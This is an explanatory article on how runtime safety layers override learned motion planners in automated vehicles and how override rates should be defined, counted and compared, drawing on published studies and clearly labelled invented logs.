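# Measuring how often safety layers override learned driving planners

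## Learned planners and the safety layers that can overrule them

A motion planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that decides where the vehicle should be over the next few seconds. Engineers have usually written planners by hand, as a search or an optimisation over possible paths. A learned planner gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Some developers add a safety layer, a separate component that checks each of the planner's proposals and replaces or alters those that fail. An intervention rate is the number of times the layer does this, divided by some measure of driving. Layers differ a great deal in what they check and how they handle failures, so very different vehicles can have the same rate.

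### The planning cycle

In each planning cycle, the planner takes in the latest sensor data and the vehicle's speed and position, computes a trajectory (a path with a time attached to every point), and sends it to the controller that steers and brakes. Fast planners repeat this 20 times a second or more, so the vehicle normally drives only the first part of each plan.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch et al., 2026) describes a learned planner called DrivoR. One neural module generates candidate trajectories from camera images, and another predicts how each would score on safety, comfort and efficiency. DrivoR uses those scores to choose its plan. Because the safety score is a network's prediction, it makes a sensible choice more likely but does not guarantee one. The scorer is therefore part of the learned planner and does not count as a safety layer.

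### Why the proof goes elsewhere

Ideally, developers would prove that the planner never proposes a collision course before the car reaches the road. But Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that tools for proving properties of neural networks need a lot of computation and do not scale to the large networks in current driving software. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model that the chip maker NVIDIA offers for driving research and development, has 34 billion parameters and turns video from up to seven cameras into a trajectory. Testing alone is a poor substitute for proof because networks can fail on inputs that look harmless. Bansal and colleagues cite work in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a network's output.

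The structure of end-to-end models also makes them harder to verify. A modular system has separate components for detection, prediction and planning, as NVIDIA explains in its safety report, and an engineer can state a requirement for each and check it. An end-to-end model goes from sensor data to trajectory without separate components to check. Maginative's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos* quotes Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on automated vehicles, as saying that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

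The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system nears an unsafe region, so the proof has to cover only the monitor and the simple controller. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form as a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when and how the fallback applies. In a vehicle, the fallback controller is whichever component supplies the motion to drive after the safety layer rejects the planner's output.

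### One cycle of a verified layer

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff give a well-documented example for cars, a safety layer they ran on a BMW 7-series. The layer accepts an intended trajectory from any planner. Because planners optimise for comfort, these trajectories usually avoid only the most likely motion of the surrounding traffic, and they can become dangerous if another road user does something unlikely but legal.

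The layer first uses set-based prediction to compute the whole region that each nearby road user could legally and physically occupy at each future moment. In the BMW experiments, the prediction allowed for other vehicles accelerating at up to 5 m/s² and pedestrians moving at up to 2 m/s. These regions grow quickly with time, so a layer that required a path avoiding them until the end of the plan would reject many ordinary proposals.

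So the layer works out how long the proposal stays safe. Pek and Althoff define an invariably safe state as one from which the vehicle can remain free of collisions for ever. The time-to-react is the last moment at which a vehicle following the proposal is still in such a state. Finding every invariably safe state is too slow for a moving car, so the layer uses a smaller set that it can compute: states with enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead, or enough room to swerve into the next lane. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the follower, the room needed for braking is

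d = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + v·δ

where v and a are the follower's speed and braking deceleration, v_b and a_b are the leader's, and δ is the reaction time. Take a car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, with both braking at 5 m/s² and the reaction time of 0.3 s from the experiments. The braking terms come to 12.5 m and the reaction to 4.5 m, so the follower needs 17 m. Because the computed set is smaller than the true one, the layer will sometimes treat a safe state as unsafe. It should never make the opposite mistake while its assumptions hold.

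The layer plans an emergency manoeuvre, called the fail-safe trajectory, that starts at the time-to-react. It tests whether braking alone keeps the vehicle clear of every predicted region and, if not, tries a swerve. The manoeuvre must end in an invariably safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place. Verification took 13, 23 and 26 milliseconds in three of the driving scenarios, which is within a 50-millisecond cycle.

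If the layer finds both a safe opening part and a fail-safe trajectory to follow it, the vehicle executes the two joined. Normally a later cycle replaces this plan before the emergency part begins. If the layer cannot complete the check, it rejects the proposal (a plan rejection), and the vehicle continues along the joined trajectory that passed in an earlier cycle. The safety argument is by induction: the vehicle starts at a standstill, which is safe, and from then on it either receives a newly verified trajectory or finishes the old one, which ends safely.

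The old trajectory may begin with the unused remainder of an earlier proposal and switch to emergency braking only later. This affects event counts, because a vehicle can have several plans rejected without braking and return to normal driving if a new proposal passes in time.

Pek and Althoff also wrote a deliberately bad planner, which chased random speeds and weaved from side to side, and placed a foam dummy of a car in the BMW's lane. The planner proposed a trajectory that accelerated to about 10 m/s and ignored the dummy. The layer calculated a time-to-react of 7 s and attached a braking manoeuvre, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments. A safety layer can prevent collisions even when the planner is bad, which is the basic reason for counting overrides alongside collisions.

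### Replacement, projection and masking

Fail-safe trajectories are one way to respond to a bad proposal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies the options for systems that learn by trial and error, and the same classification applies to planners generally. It starts from a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the layer can verify that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise.

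Under replacement, the vehicle executes the proposed action if φ = 1 and a substitute if φ = 0. The substitute can be a random draw from the verified actions or the output of a failsafe controller, and it need not be related to the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues regard the failsafe controller as the only feasible choice when the scene is complex and time is short, because computing the full set of verified actions takes too long.

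In projection, the safety layer selects the verified action â closest to the proposed action a by minimising dist(a, â). For example, a request for 2 m/s² of acceleration might become 1.5 m/s². The distance between the two actions is the correction size. Projection needs a meaningful distance, which may not exist when the planner picks from a list such as "keep lane" or "change lane".

Masking acts beforehand. The layer removes every action it cannot verify, and the planner chooses from what is left.

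An override is a planning cycle in which the vehicle executes something other than the learned planner's proposal. Overrides by replacement or projection can be identified if the system logs both the proposal and the executed action. The executed action alone is not enough because, as Cao and colleagues observe, a filter can map many different unsafe proposals to the same output. Masking produces no overrides, so a masked system has an intervention rate of zero by construction, even if the mask heavily shapes the driving. To measure the mask's effect, a tester would have to record how much it removed or what the planner would have picked without it.

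Some newer designs are harder to classify. Cao and colleagues' AutoSafe blends the learned action a with a safe action a_safe, executing (1 − λ)·a + λ·a_safe, where λ moves from 0 towards 1 as risk rises. Taken literally, any λ above zero is an override whenever the two actions differ, so the size of λ is much more informative than a count of overrides. In Synergistic Simplex, when a proposal fails, the safety layer sends back the violated constraints and requests another. It imposes its own action only if the second proposal also fails, so the vehicle may still follow the learned component's plan after a proposal has been rejected.

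### What "verified" covers

A safety layer should be called verified only if it is backed by a proof under stated assumptions. Many published layers are rule-based. They check a proposed plan against fixed criteria, such as a minimum gap or no collision with a single predicted path for each neighbour. SafetyNet, a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer, is an example. Such rules may work very well in practice, but nobody has proved that a safe alternative still exists when they reject a plan.

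Bansal and colleagues explicitly state the assumptions behind their proof: the check never passes an unsafe action, the vehicle starts in a state from which the layer can always produce a safe action leading to another such state, and the layer operates within its stated limits. The theorem follows almost immediately from these assumptions, and the hard part is making them true of a real car.

Perception is probably the hardest part to guarantee. Pek and Althoff assume that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, instead uses a laser-based detector that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This bound excludes low objects far away and limits the speed at which the vehicle is provably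 safe.

The vehicle model's predictions must cover everything the real system might do, allowing for disturbances and modelling error. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. Pek and Althoff use a simplified linear model for the emergency manoeuvre and suggest enlarging the obstacles to allow for tracking errors, but they do not develop this idea.

Safety layers usually guarantee what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, which means that an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a failure of the layer. Pek and Althoff criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and braking responses, because it lacks a formal specification and relies on other road users following common-sense rules that they may break. The criticism about specification seems stronger, since Pek and Althoff's own guarantee also rests largely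 on legal behaviour, although their prediction method can adjust for individual road users who misbehave.

A formally verified safety layer may well override the same planner more often than a looser rule-based one would. Krasowski and colleagues note that a sound safety function may reject safe actions. Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and Bansal and colleagues report that its caution can reduce performance substantially even when the learned component has no fault.

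### Closed-loop simulation and log replay

In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's actions determine the situations it meets next, so braking late in one cycle leaves a shorter gap in the following one. An open-loop test scores a proposed trajectory without driving it. NVIDIA reports that closed-loop runs of Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 reconstructed scenes exposed collisions and close encounters that open-loop measures missed.

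In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded motion and do not react to the tested vehicle, so a car behind may hit it if it brakes where the original vehicle did not. Pek and Althoff used a different setup for urban traffic, in which the safety layer checked a human driver's recorded inputs after the drive. On the worst of their four drives, 1.64% of verification attempts failed.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

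Production software uses the same broad arrangement. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end stack (the full chain of software from sensors to control) does the core driving, while a classical safety stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. It says its software for the new S-Class also combines end-to-end AI with parallel classical stacks, in an architecture ready for Level 4, where the system drives without a human supervisor within set conditions.

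Public accounts differ somewhat on how the arbiter chooses between the learned and classical stacks. In a diagram in its Halos safety brief, NVIDIA (2025) shows guardrails that send either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" to the controls, which seems to describe a check on the learned plan. At the CES trade show in January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to a simpler guardrail system when the system is not very confident (TechInformed, 2026). RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks whichever path is safest and most comfortable. The difference affects any count of overrides, because an arbiter that compares two plans can choose the classical one even when the learned one is acceptable, which would be an override without a plan rejection.

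The evidence so far suggests that NVIDIA's safety layer is rule-based. In a June 2026 post on its robotaxi software, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and claims no formal proof of the driving plan. Its product page calls the classical stack "safety-certified", but such certification is evidence about engineering standards and fault handling, and is not by itself a mathematical proof about collisions.

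None of these NVIDIA pages gives the share of cycles, kilometres or hours in which the arbiter refuses the learned stack. Neither does the company's current NVIDIA Halos page, or its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, where it pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". The closest available information is a second-hand report by RoboHorizon that Sarah Tariq, the NVIDIA vice-president responsible for the driving software, said the chosen path is usually the AI's. "Usually" could mean a refusal in every third cycle or one in every million. Other developers may publish a refusal rate.

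## Deciding what counts as an override and what to divide it by

Whoever publishes a refusal rate chooses both its numerator and its denominator. The numerator can be the number of rejected plans, overridden cycles or whole episodes of intervention. The denominator can be the number of cycles, hours, kilometres or test scenarios. Two teams could therefore analyse the same drive and correctly report rates of 5% and 17.5%.

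In an invented log, a vehicle with a learned planner and a fail-safe layer drives for 30 minutes and covers 15 km. It plans 10 times a second, for a total of 18,000 cycles. The testers divide the drive into 120 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The layer rejects 2,700 plans and overrides the planner in 900 cycles. Those 900 cycles form 24 episodes, which occur in 21 of the scenarios.

### Rejected plans and overridden cycles

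The log contains three times as many plan rejections as overrides because a rejection does not necessarily change the vehicle's motion. After a rejection in Pek and Althoff's design, the vehicle first finishes the safe part of the last accepted plan.

If 2 seconds of the safe stretch remain when the rejections begin, the layer can reject 20 plans in a row before the emergency manoeuvre starts. If a new proposal passes after 1.5 seconds, the log contains 15 rejections and no overrides. If the rejections last for 3 seconds, it contains 30 rejections and 10 overrides. Every overridden cycle in the invented log was also rejected, so in the other 1,800 rejected cycles the vehicle was still following an earlier proposal.

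A script that compares the executed action with the planner's latest proposal will overcount overrides. It could report as many as 2,700, because the old and new proposals usually differ a little. It is more useful to count an override only when the vehicle leaves the motion that the planner proposed and the layer accepted, as the invented log does. The rejection count then measures how often the planner proposes something the layer cannot accept, and the override count measures how often passengers feel the result.

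Published papers do not always distinguish plan rejections from interventions. On Pek and Althoff's worst urban drive, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). They call this an "intervention rate", but it is a plan rejection rate because the safety layer never moved the car.

Designs in which the planner proposes several actions need a further rule. Krasowski and colleagues describe a system in which the planner ranks possible actions and the safety layer executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the layer executes the third action, it has rejected the planner's first choice, but the executed action still came from the planner. Logging the executed action's rank lets readers decide whether to count such cases as overrides.

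A planner can also have its own fallback. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planner that optimises each trajectory using weights learned from simulated passengers' preferences. When the optimiser finds no solution, the planner substitutes a crude default that sets acceleration to zero and steers the wheels towards straight ahead. A separate rule-based supervisor, which has no formal guarantee, then checks whatever the planner sends. The default therefore counts as a proposal, which only the supervisor can override.

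If a plan fails the supervisor's check, the supervisor tries a fixed set of constant commands and picks one that passes and stays close to the current speed and heading. If none passes, it picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest. Mo and colleagues report that the supervisor intervened on 1.621% of control steps during learning, and that on 34 steps no candidate passed. Those 34 steps should be reported separately, because a pooled rate doesn't distinguish them from overrides where the supervisor found a command that passed.

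### Correction size and its threshold

Overrides are usually obvious with replacement but harder to count with projection. In principle, a projecting layer leaves a safe proposal unchanged, and Cao and colleagues class both projection and replacement as binary intervention logic. But a numerical solver may return 1.4999998 when the planner proposed 1.5, and a test for exact equality would count that rounding error as an override. Some real corrections are also too small for anyone in the vehicle to notice.

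Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, therefore count a correction only above a tolerance. Their filter is verified under the assumption of a known bound on the model's error, and they tested it in simulation and on a small drone. Leaving aside the weights they allow for different inputs, a step counts when

‖a − a′‖ / ‖a′‖ ≥ ε

where a is the proposed action, a′ the executed one and ε the tolerance, which they set to 0.1. They say that the right tolerance depends on how sensitive the system is to changes in its input.

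For a car, a relative tolerance can count small corrections as overrides when the values are near zero. Cutting an acceleration from 0.10 to 0.05 m/s² counts because the change is 100% of the corrected value, while a cut twice as large, from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s², does not count because it is only about 5%. Absolute thresholds in physical units, set separately for acceleration and steering, avoid this problem.

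The invented log could equally have come from a projecting layer that altered all 2,700 proposals failing the check, but only 900 of them by more than the threshold. Without the threshold, the override share would be 15% instead of 5%.

The average correction size also depends on which cycles are counted. If the 900 corrections average 1.2 m/s², the mean over all 18,000 cycles is 0.06 m/s², with the other cycles counted as zero. Both figures are legitimate, but they differ by a factor of 20, and readers can't tell which one a report is using if it gives only "mean correction".

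The number of corrections and their size can also move in opposite directions. In the drone experiments, a standard filter that minimised only the immediate correction made 76 corrections in 497 steps on average, while a version that took ten steps into account made 194. But the total magnitude of the corrections fell from 2.96 to 2.03 m, and the largest single correction fell from 0.46 to 0.30 m (in metres because the inputs were target positions). The second filter intervened earlier and more gently, but ranking the two by number of corrections would favour the first, which was jerkier.

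*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports a similar split between the frequency and size of corrections in hardware driving tests. From straights to the tightest corners, the filter changed the driver's command in 81% to 94% of samples, while the size of the torque corrections roughly doubled. Close to the safety boundary, the applied steering had the same sign as the driver's in only 12% to 37% of the corrected samples. Neither a count nor an average size would show that the filter often steered the other way, so the sign is also worth logging for steering.

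### What to measure when the layer masks actions

Since masking leaves no overrides to count, testers need a substitute. For a planner that picks from a list, the simplest is the share of actions removed:

share removed = 1 − (number of allowed actions / number of all actions)

This treats an action the planner would never choose the same as its favourite. If the planner assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s, a better measure is the probability removed:

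probability removed = 1 − Σ π(a|s), summed over the allowed actions

Krasowski and colleagues' formula for a masked policy already contains this sum, because it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum to make them add up to 1 again. Suppose a planner with five manoeuvres gives 80% to "change left" and 5% to each of the others. Masking only "change left" removes 20% of the actions but 80% of the probability, while masking three of the others removes 60% of the actions but 15% of the probability. The first mask interferes far more with what the planner was about to do.

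A planner trained with the mask on never tries the masked actions, so it may never learn sensible probabilities for them. The probability that the mask removes may then be a poor measure of how well the planner chooses actions.

Continuous actions need a different approach. Krasowski and colleagues' continuous mask rescales the full action range to fit the allowed one. If the full range is −4 to 4 m/s² and the allowed range is −2 to 2, a request for 3 becomes 1.5, and a request for 1 becomes 0.5 even though 1 was already allowed. Whenever the mask is active, comparing actions before and after it would count almost every cycle as an override. The fraction of the range that the mask removes, here one half, is easier to interpret.

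### Grouping cycles into episodes

When an override brakes the car for two seconds, a passenger feels one event, but the log records 20 overridden cycles. Grouping those cycles into one episode is harder when the override switches on and off repeatedly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call this chattering. The controller heads for a constraint, the filter pushes it back, the controller's next input is safe and passes, and the controller heads for the constraint again. One parked van could produce half a dozen short overrides this way.

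So testers need a rule for merging runs separated by short gaps. Suppose the invented log contains 60 unbroken runs of overridden cycles, and 36 of the gaps between them are shorter than 1 second. Merging the runs on either side of those gaps leaves the 24 episodes. Raising the limit to 5 seconds merges three more pairs and reduces the count to 21.

| Merging rule | Episodes | Per hour | Per km |
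|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No merging | 60 | 120 | 4.0 |
| Gaps under 1 s | 24 | 48 | 1.6 |
| Gaps under 5 s | 21 | 42 | 1.4 |

The vehicle's motion is the same in every row. The count of 900 overridden cycles also stays the same, unless the tester adds the merged gaps to it. If the 36 short gaps average 0.4 seconds, adding them raises the override time share from 5% to 5.8%.

No single time limit for merging runs into episodes suits every vehicle. It should be long enough to merge chattering but short enough to keep separate hazards apart. At this drive's average speed of 30 km/h, the vehicle covers about 8 m in 1 second and 42 m in 5 seconds, so a 5-second limit could merge events at two different driveways. Publishing the number of unmerged runs alongside the episode count takes little extra work and shows how much merging changes the count.

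### Choosing the denominator

The table gives the main rates for the invented drive. The last row assumes that the drive included 48 encounters in which another road user crossed, merged or braked hard ahead, and that each of the 24 episodes occurred in a different encounter.

| Rate | Formula | Invented drive | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan rejection rate | rejected plans / cycles | 2,700 / 18,000 = 15% | Whether the motion changed |
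| Override time share | overridden time / driving time | 90 s / 1,800 s = 5% | Whether there was one long event or many short ones |
| Episodes per hour | episodes / hours | 24 / 0.5 = 48 | How long each episode lasted |
| Episodes per km | episodes / kilometres | 24 / 15 = 1.6 | Duration, and the effect of speed |
| Scenario share | scenarios with an override / all scenarios | 21 / 120 = 17.5% | How many overrides each scenario had |
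| Encounter share | encounters with an override / all encounters | 24 / 48 = 50% | Overrides outside encounters, and how common encounters are |

If all cycles have the same length, the share of overridden cycles equals the override time share. The raw count, however, depends on how often the system plans. At 20 cycles a second, the same drive would produce about 1,800 overridden cycles, but the share would still be 5%.

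An override share based on time depends on whether time spent stationary is counted. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* reports that the filter changed the driver's command in 84.1% of *moving* samples. If the invented vehicle spent 6 of its 30 minutes at red lights, with no overrides during that time, its override share of moving time would be 90 / 1,440 seconds, or 6.25%. Leaving out standstill makes sense if waiting at lights dilutes the figure, but it is a poor choice if the layer responds to trouble by stopping, because the time it holds the vehicle still would not be counted.

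Distance is a familiar denominator from accident statistics, but the rate per kilometre also depends on speed. A vehicle with 48 episodes an hour has 1.6 per km at 30 km/h and 0.8 per km at 60 km/h. Long stops triggered by the safety layer also reduce the distance driven in a fixed time, which raises the rate per kilometre even if the number of episodes stays the same.

The scenario share depends on where the testers divide one scenario from the next, so it is close to meaningless without the scenario length. If they joined the invented scenarios in pairs to make 60 of 30 seconds each, between 11 and 21 of them, or 18% to 35%, would contain an override. The share would be at the higher end if the overrides were well spread out.

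Scenarios that end early cause a less obvious problem, because the override rate then depends on how the scenarios are combined. If one scenario runs for 150 cycles without an override and another ends after 30 cycles, 15 of them overridden, averaging the two scenario rates gives 25%, while pooling the cycles gives 15 / 180, or 8.3%. The pooled rate is the fraction of driving under override, while the average gives every scenario equal weight, which may be what a tester wants if each stands for a different kind of hazard.

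Of these denominators, only the number of encounters accounts for how often the planner had a chance to go wrong. A second drive of 15 km on a quiet road might have 4 encounters and 2 override episodes. Its rate would be 0.13 episodes per km, a twelfth of the first drive's, even though the layer intervened in half of the encounters on both drives. The planner may be no better on the quiet road. The Hamilton-Jacobi tests showed how much the override rate can depend on the situation, as the filter changed 99% of commands near the safety boundary and 15% in the tenth of samples with the highest safety values.

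Encounter counts also have a weakness, because they depend on how an encounter is defined. The definition should be based on what other road users do. If it is based on how close the tested vehicle comes to them, a planner that keeps its distance will have fewer encounters and get no credit for those it avoided.

### NVIDIA's 2016 "autonomy" formula

An early and much simpler measure turned interventions into a percentage by counting each one as a fixed amount of time. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network trained at NVIDIA to steer from a single camera image. The simulator played back recorded video, shifting each frame to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the simulated car drifted more than 1 m from the lane centre, the simulator recorded a virtual human intervention and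 put the car back on the centre line. These interventions were triggered by a fixed rule standing in for a person, as the system had no safety layer.

Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real driver would need 6 seconds to take over, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering. They defined

autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 s) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100%

Their worked example has 10 interventions in 600 seconds, so one intervention every minute gives a respectable-sounding 90%. Each percentage point below 100 corresponds to 6 interventions an hour, so the formula presents an hourly count as a share of time.

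Counting the invented log's 24 episodes as interventions gives an autonomy of 92%. The measured share of time spent in override implies 95%, because the episodes last 3.75 seconds on average and the formula counts each one as 6. Counting the 60 unmerged runs instead lowers autonomy to 80%. With more than 300 interventions in the half hour, the formula would give a negative value.

Bojarski and colleagues also measured autonomy in the road tests, but calculated it differently. They used the fraction of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and reported about 98% for a typical drive. That figure does not imply 12 interventions an hour, because the calculation did not count 6 seconds for each intervention.

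### Three separate measures in a cruise control study

In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reported interventions without combining them into one score. They simulated adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed while keeping a gap to the vehicle ahead. The controller proposes a number between −1 and 1, which the vehicle converts into a force between 6,000 N of braking and 4,000 N of drive, so a change of 0.01 equals 50 N.

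Every 0.1 seconds, the safety filter searches for the action closest to the proposal that keeps the predicted gap and speed within limits under several models of the vehicle. If it finds none, or if the solver's answer fails a final check, the vehicle brakes as hard as the model allows. The filter is not formally verified. Zhou and colleagues give conditions under which a safety bound would hold for a single step, but they did not show that emergency braking meets them, and they describe the safety results as empirical.

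They define the three measures as follows:

- Projection frequency is the fraction of executed steps that the solver flags as projected. For one baseline, they compared the applied action with the proposed one instead.
- Action correction is the mean of |a − a_π|, where a is the applied action and a_π the controller's proposal.
- Emergency fallback is the fraction of executed steps in which a failed solution or a failed check triggers the emergency braking.

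Separating the measures matters because two filters can rank differently on them. In the main comparison, the adaptive filter projected fewer steps than a simpler baseline (6.63% against 8.11%) but used emergency braking more often (0.95% against 0.60%). The two percentages should not be added, because the definitions do not specify whether an emergency step can also be flagged as projected.

Here too, an accurate headline rate could be low or high depending on the denominator. In a smaller set of 180 runs, the adaptive filter used emergency braking in 1,241 of 90,000 steps, or 1.4%, but it did so at least once in 145 of the runs, or 81%.

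Zhou and colleagues also traced the cause of each emergency step. In 808 of the 1,241, no action satisfied all the constraints. In the other 433, an acceptable action existed but the solver failed to return one, so about a third of the emergency braking came from a fault in the filter's software. The original logs did not record the cause, so the team reran the same episodes with extra logging.

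## Measuring overrides in closed-loop simulation

A simulator can repeat a drive exactly. When Zhou and colleagues reran their episodes to trace the causes of emergency braking, every state and applied action matched the first run. A tester can therefore change one component, rerun the scenario and attribute any difference to that change. To measure an override rate, the tester freezes the planner and safety layer, chooses the scenarios and traffic, logs every cycle, and repeats the runs from many random starts.

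### Freezing the planner and the layer

The tester needs to hold constant everything that affects the count, including the planner's weights, the layer's thresholds, the solver's time limit and the fallback controller. If the planner is still learning, the measured rate is an average over many planners. Mo and colleagues' figure of 1.621% is such an average. They tested nine combinations of simulated passenger and susceptibility to motion sickness, with 256 learning drives for each. They updated the planner's weights after every eight drives, so the figure pools 32 sets of weights per combination.

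A single constant in the layer can also change the rate. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, describes a layer for a highway planner trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The layer relies on barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive when the vehicle is safe with room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. For the car ahead, h is the actual gap minus the gap needed to brake safely. The layer requires

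ḣ ≥ −γh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The vehicle may use up spare distance quickly when it has plenty, but must do so more and more slowly as it approaches the edge. If a proposal breaks the condition, the layer corrects it by projection.

With 6 m to spare and Wang's default γ of 3 per second, the safety layer lets the spare distance shrink at up to 18 m/s. Lowering γ to 0.5 reduces that limit to 3 m/s, so the safety layer now overrides a proposal that would shrink the distance at 4 m/s, and the override rate rises even though the planner is the same.

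Some layers also change their own thresholds as they drive. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the layer a budget B for a "safety cost" that rises as the vehicle gets close to others. After t of T steps, with C of the budget spent, the layer accepts an action only if its cost is at most about

τ = (B − C) / (T − t)

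and it lowers this limit further in dense or changing traffic. Take a budget of 10 over 100 steps. If the vehicle has spent 5 by the halfway point, the limit is 0.1. If it has spent 8, the limit is 0.04, and an action with a cost of 0.07 fails where it would otherwise have passed. For a layer like this, the tester freezes the update rule and resets the layer's memory before each run. Zhou and colleagues do the same with their adaptive filter.

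### Choosing the scenarios and the other road users

In the simplest simulations, traffic follows a script. In Zhou and colleagues' braking scenario, for example, both cars start at about 15 m/s with a gap of about 32 m, and the leading car brakes at 4 m/s² between seconds 10 and 12. In the stop-and-go scenario, the leading car brakes between seconds 8 and 10.5. Each run varies the starting speeds by up to 1.5 m/s and the gap by up to 15%.

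The runs have to be long enough for the hazard to develop. In one set of 120 runs, the unfiltered controllers kept a safe gap in 66.7% of runs when the test stopped after 10 seconds, but in only 7.5% when it lasted 25 seconds. Extending the test to 50 seconds made no further difference. In one of the two scenarios, a 10-second test ends just as the leading car begins to brake.

Scripted vehicles do not respond to the tested car. Mo and colleagues instead put 18 vehicles on a three-lane highway and controlled them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance from the car ahead and that car's speed. Their planner used the same formula to predict how those vehicles would move, so its predictions were probably better than they would be on a real road, which would tend to lower the override rate. Wang used both recorded German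 highway traffic and interactive scenarios in a traffic simulator. Results from the two should stay separate, because only the interactive traffic can make room for the tested car.

The tester also has to decide what the safety layer can perceive. Mo et al. and Zhou et al. both gave it exact positions and speeds from the simulator. On a real vehicle, sensor errors could raise or lower the override rate, since a phantom obstacle causes an unnecessary override and a missed obstacle prevents a necessary one.

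### Logging every cycle

For each cycle, the log needs the proposal, the layer's verdict, the reason for the verdict and the executed action. It should also record which component produced the executed action. An invented extract for a cruise controller might look like this, with accelerations in m/s²:

| Time | Proposal | Verdict | Reason | Executed | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| 12.0 s | 0.8 | pass | – | 0.8 | planner |
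| 12.1 s | 0.8 | fail | gap to car ahead | 0.2 | nearest safe action |
| 12.2 s | 0.9 | fail | no action meets every constraint | −4.0 | emergency braking |
| 12.3 s | 0.9 | fail | solver returned no answer | −4.0 | emergency braking |

The last two rows have the same executed action, but only the first of them reflects a dangerous situation; the other reflects a software fault.

The reason field should also show when the layer has relaxed its rules, because a correction made under relaxed rules provides weaker protection than an ordinary one. If Wang's layer finds no action that meets all its constraints, for example after an illegal cut-in, it drops the requirement to keep a full safe distance from the car behind and requires only that the two do not collide. It also allows the vehicle more than one step to return to safety.

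Finally, the log should include the vehicle's resulting motion, because an override can cause new problems. Mo and colleagues found 106 steps on which the simulated car exceeded its normal motion limits. The planner's own crude default caused 90 of them and the supervisor caused 16. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². A log of verdicts alone would record that the supervisor intervened on those 16 steps, but not that its interventions made the car exceed the limits.

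### Repeating over seeds

A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as starting positions. The tester runs many seeds and uses the same ones for every version being compared. Zhou and colleagues used 25 starts for each combination of controller, vehicle condition and scenario. With 12 controllers, four conditions and two scenarios, that made 2,400 runs per filter. They tested every filter with the same starts and the same leading car.

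Networks trained with the same code but different random seeds can behave quite differently, so an override rate measured on one trained network describes that network, not the training method. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues trained each version in their benchmark with ten seeds.

### How overrides change what the planner meets next

In closed-loop simulation, the number of planner proposals that fail the safety layer's checks generally depends on whether the layer intervenes or only records the failures. When the layer brakes, the vehicle starts the next cycle slower and further back than it otherwise would have, so the planner faces a different situation.

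The share of proposals that fail can be written as

rejection rate = Σ d(s) · p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the planner's proposal fails in situation s, and d(s) is the share of cycles the vehicle spends in that situation. Freezing the planner and a layer without memory fixes p, but switching the layer on changes d.

Suppose a planner's proposals fail in 1% of ordinary cycles and in 50% of cycles spent close behind another vehicle. The overall rate then depends on how often the car gets close:

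| Run | Cycles spent close behind | Proposals that fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner alone | 10% | 5.9% |
| With a layer that restores a comfortable gap | 2% | 2.0% |
| With a layer that holds the car at the minimum gap | 30% | 15.7% |

A safety layer can reduce the number of later overrides by getting the vehicle out of danger, or increase it by keeping the vehicle in a situation where the planner keeps making the same bad proposal.

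Zhou and colleagues, for example, compared two versions of a filter that differed only in that one required an extra safety margin. The stricter version corrected fewer proposals (6.35% of steps against 6.69%), and more of its runs kept a safe gap (2,102 of 2,400 against 1,993). If both cars had met the same situations, the stricter version would have corrected at least as many proposals, because any proposal that passes with the margin also passes without it. Its earlier corrections probably kept the car out of situations that would have needed more of them. The count could also have fallen because some corrections turned into emergency braking, but in a smaller set of 180 runs both versions braked this way on 1.32% of steps.

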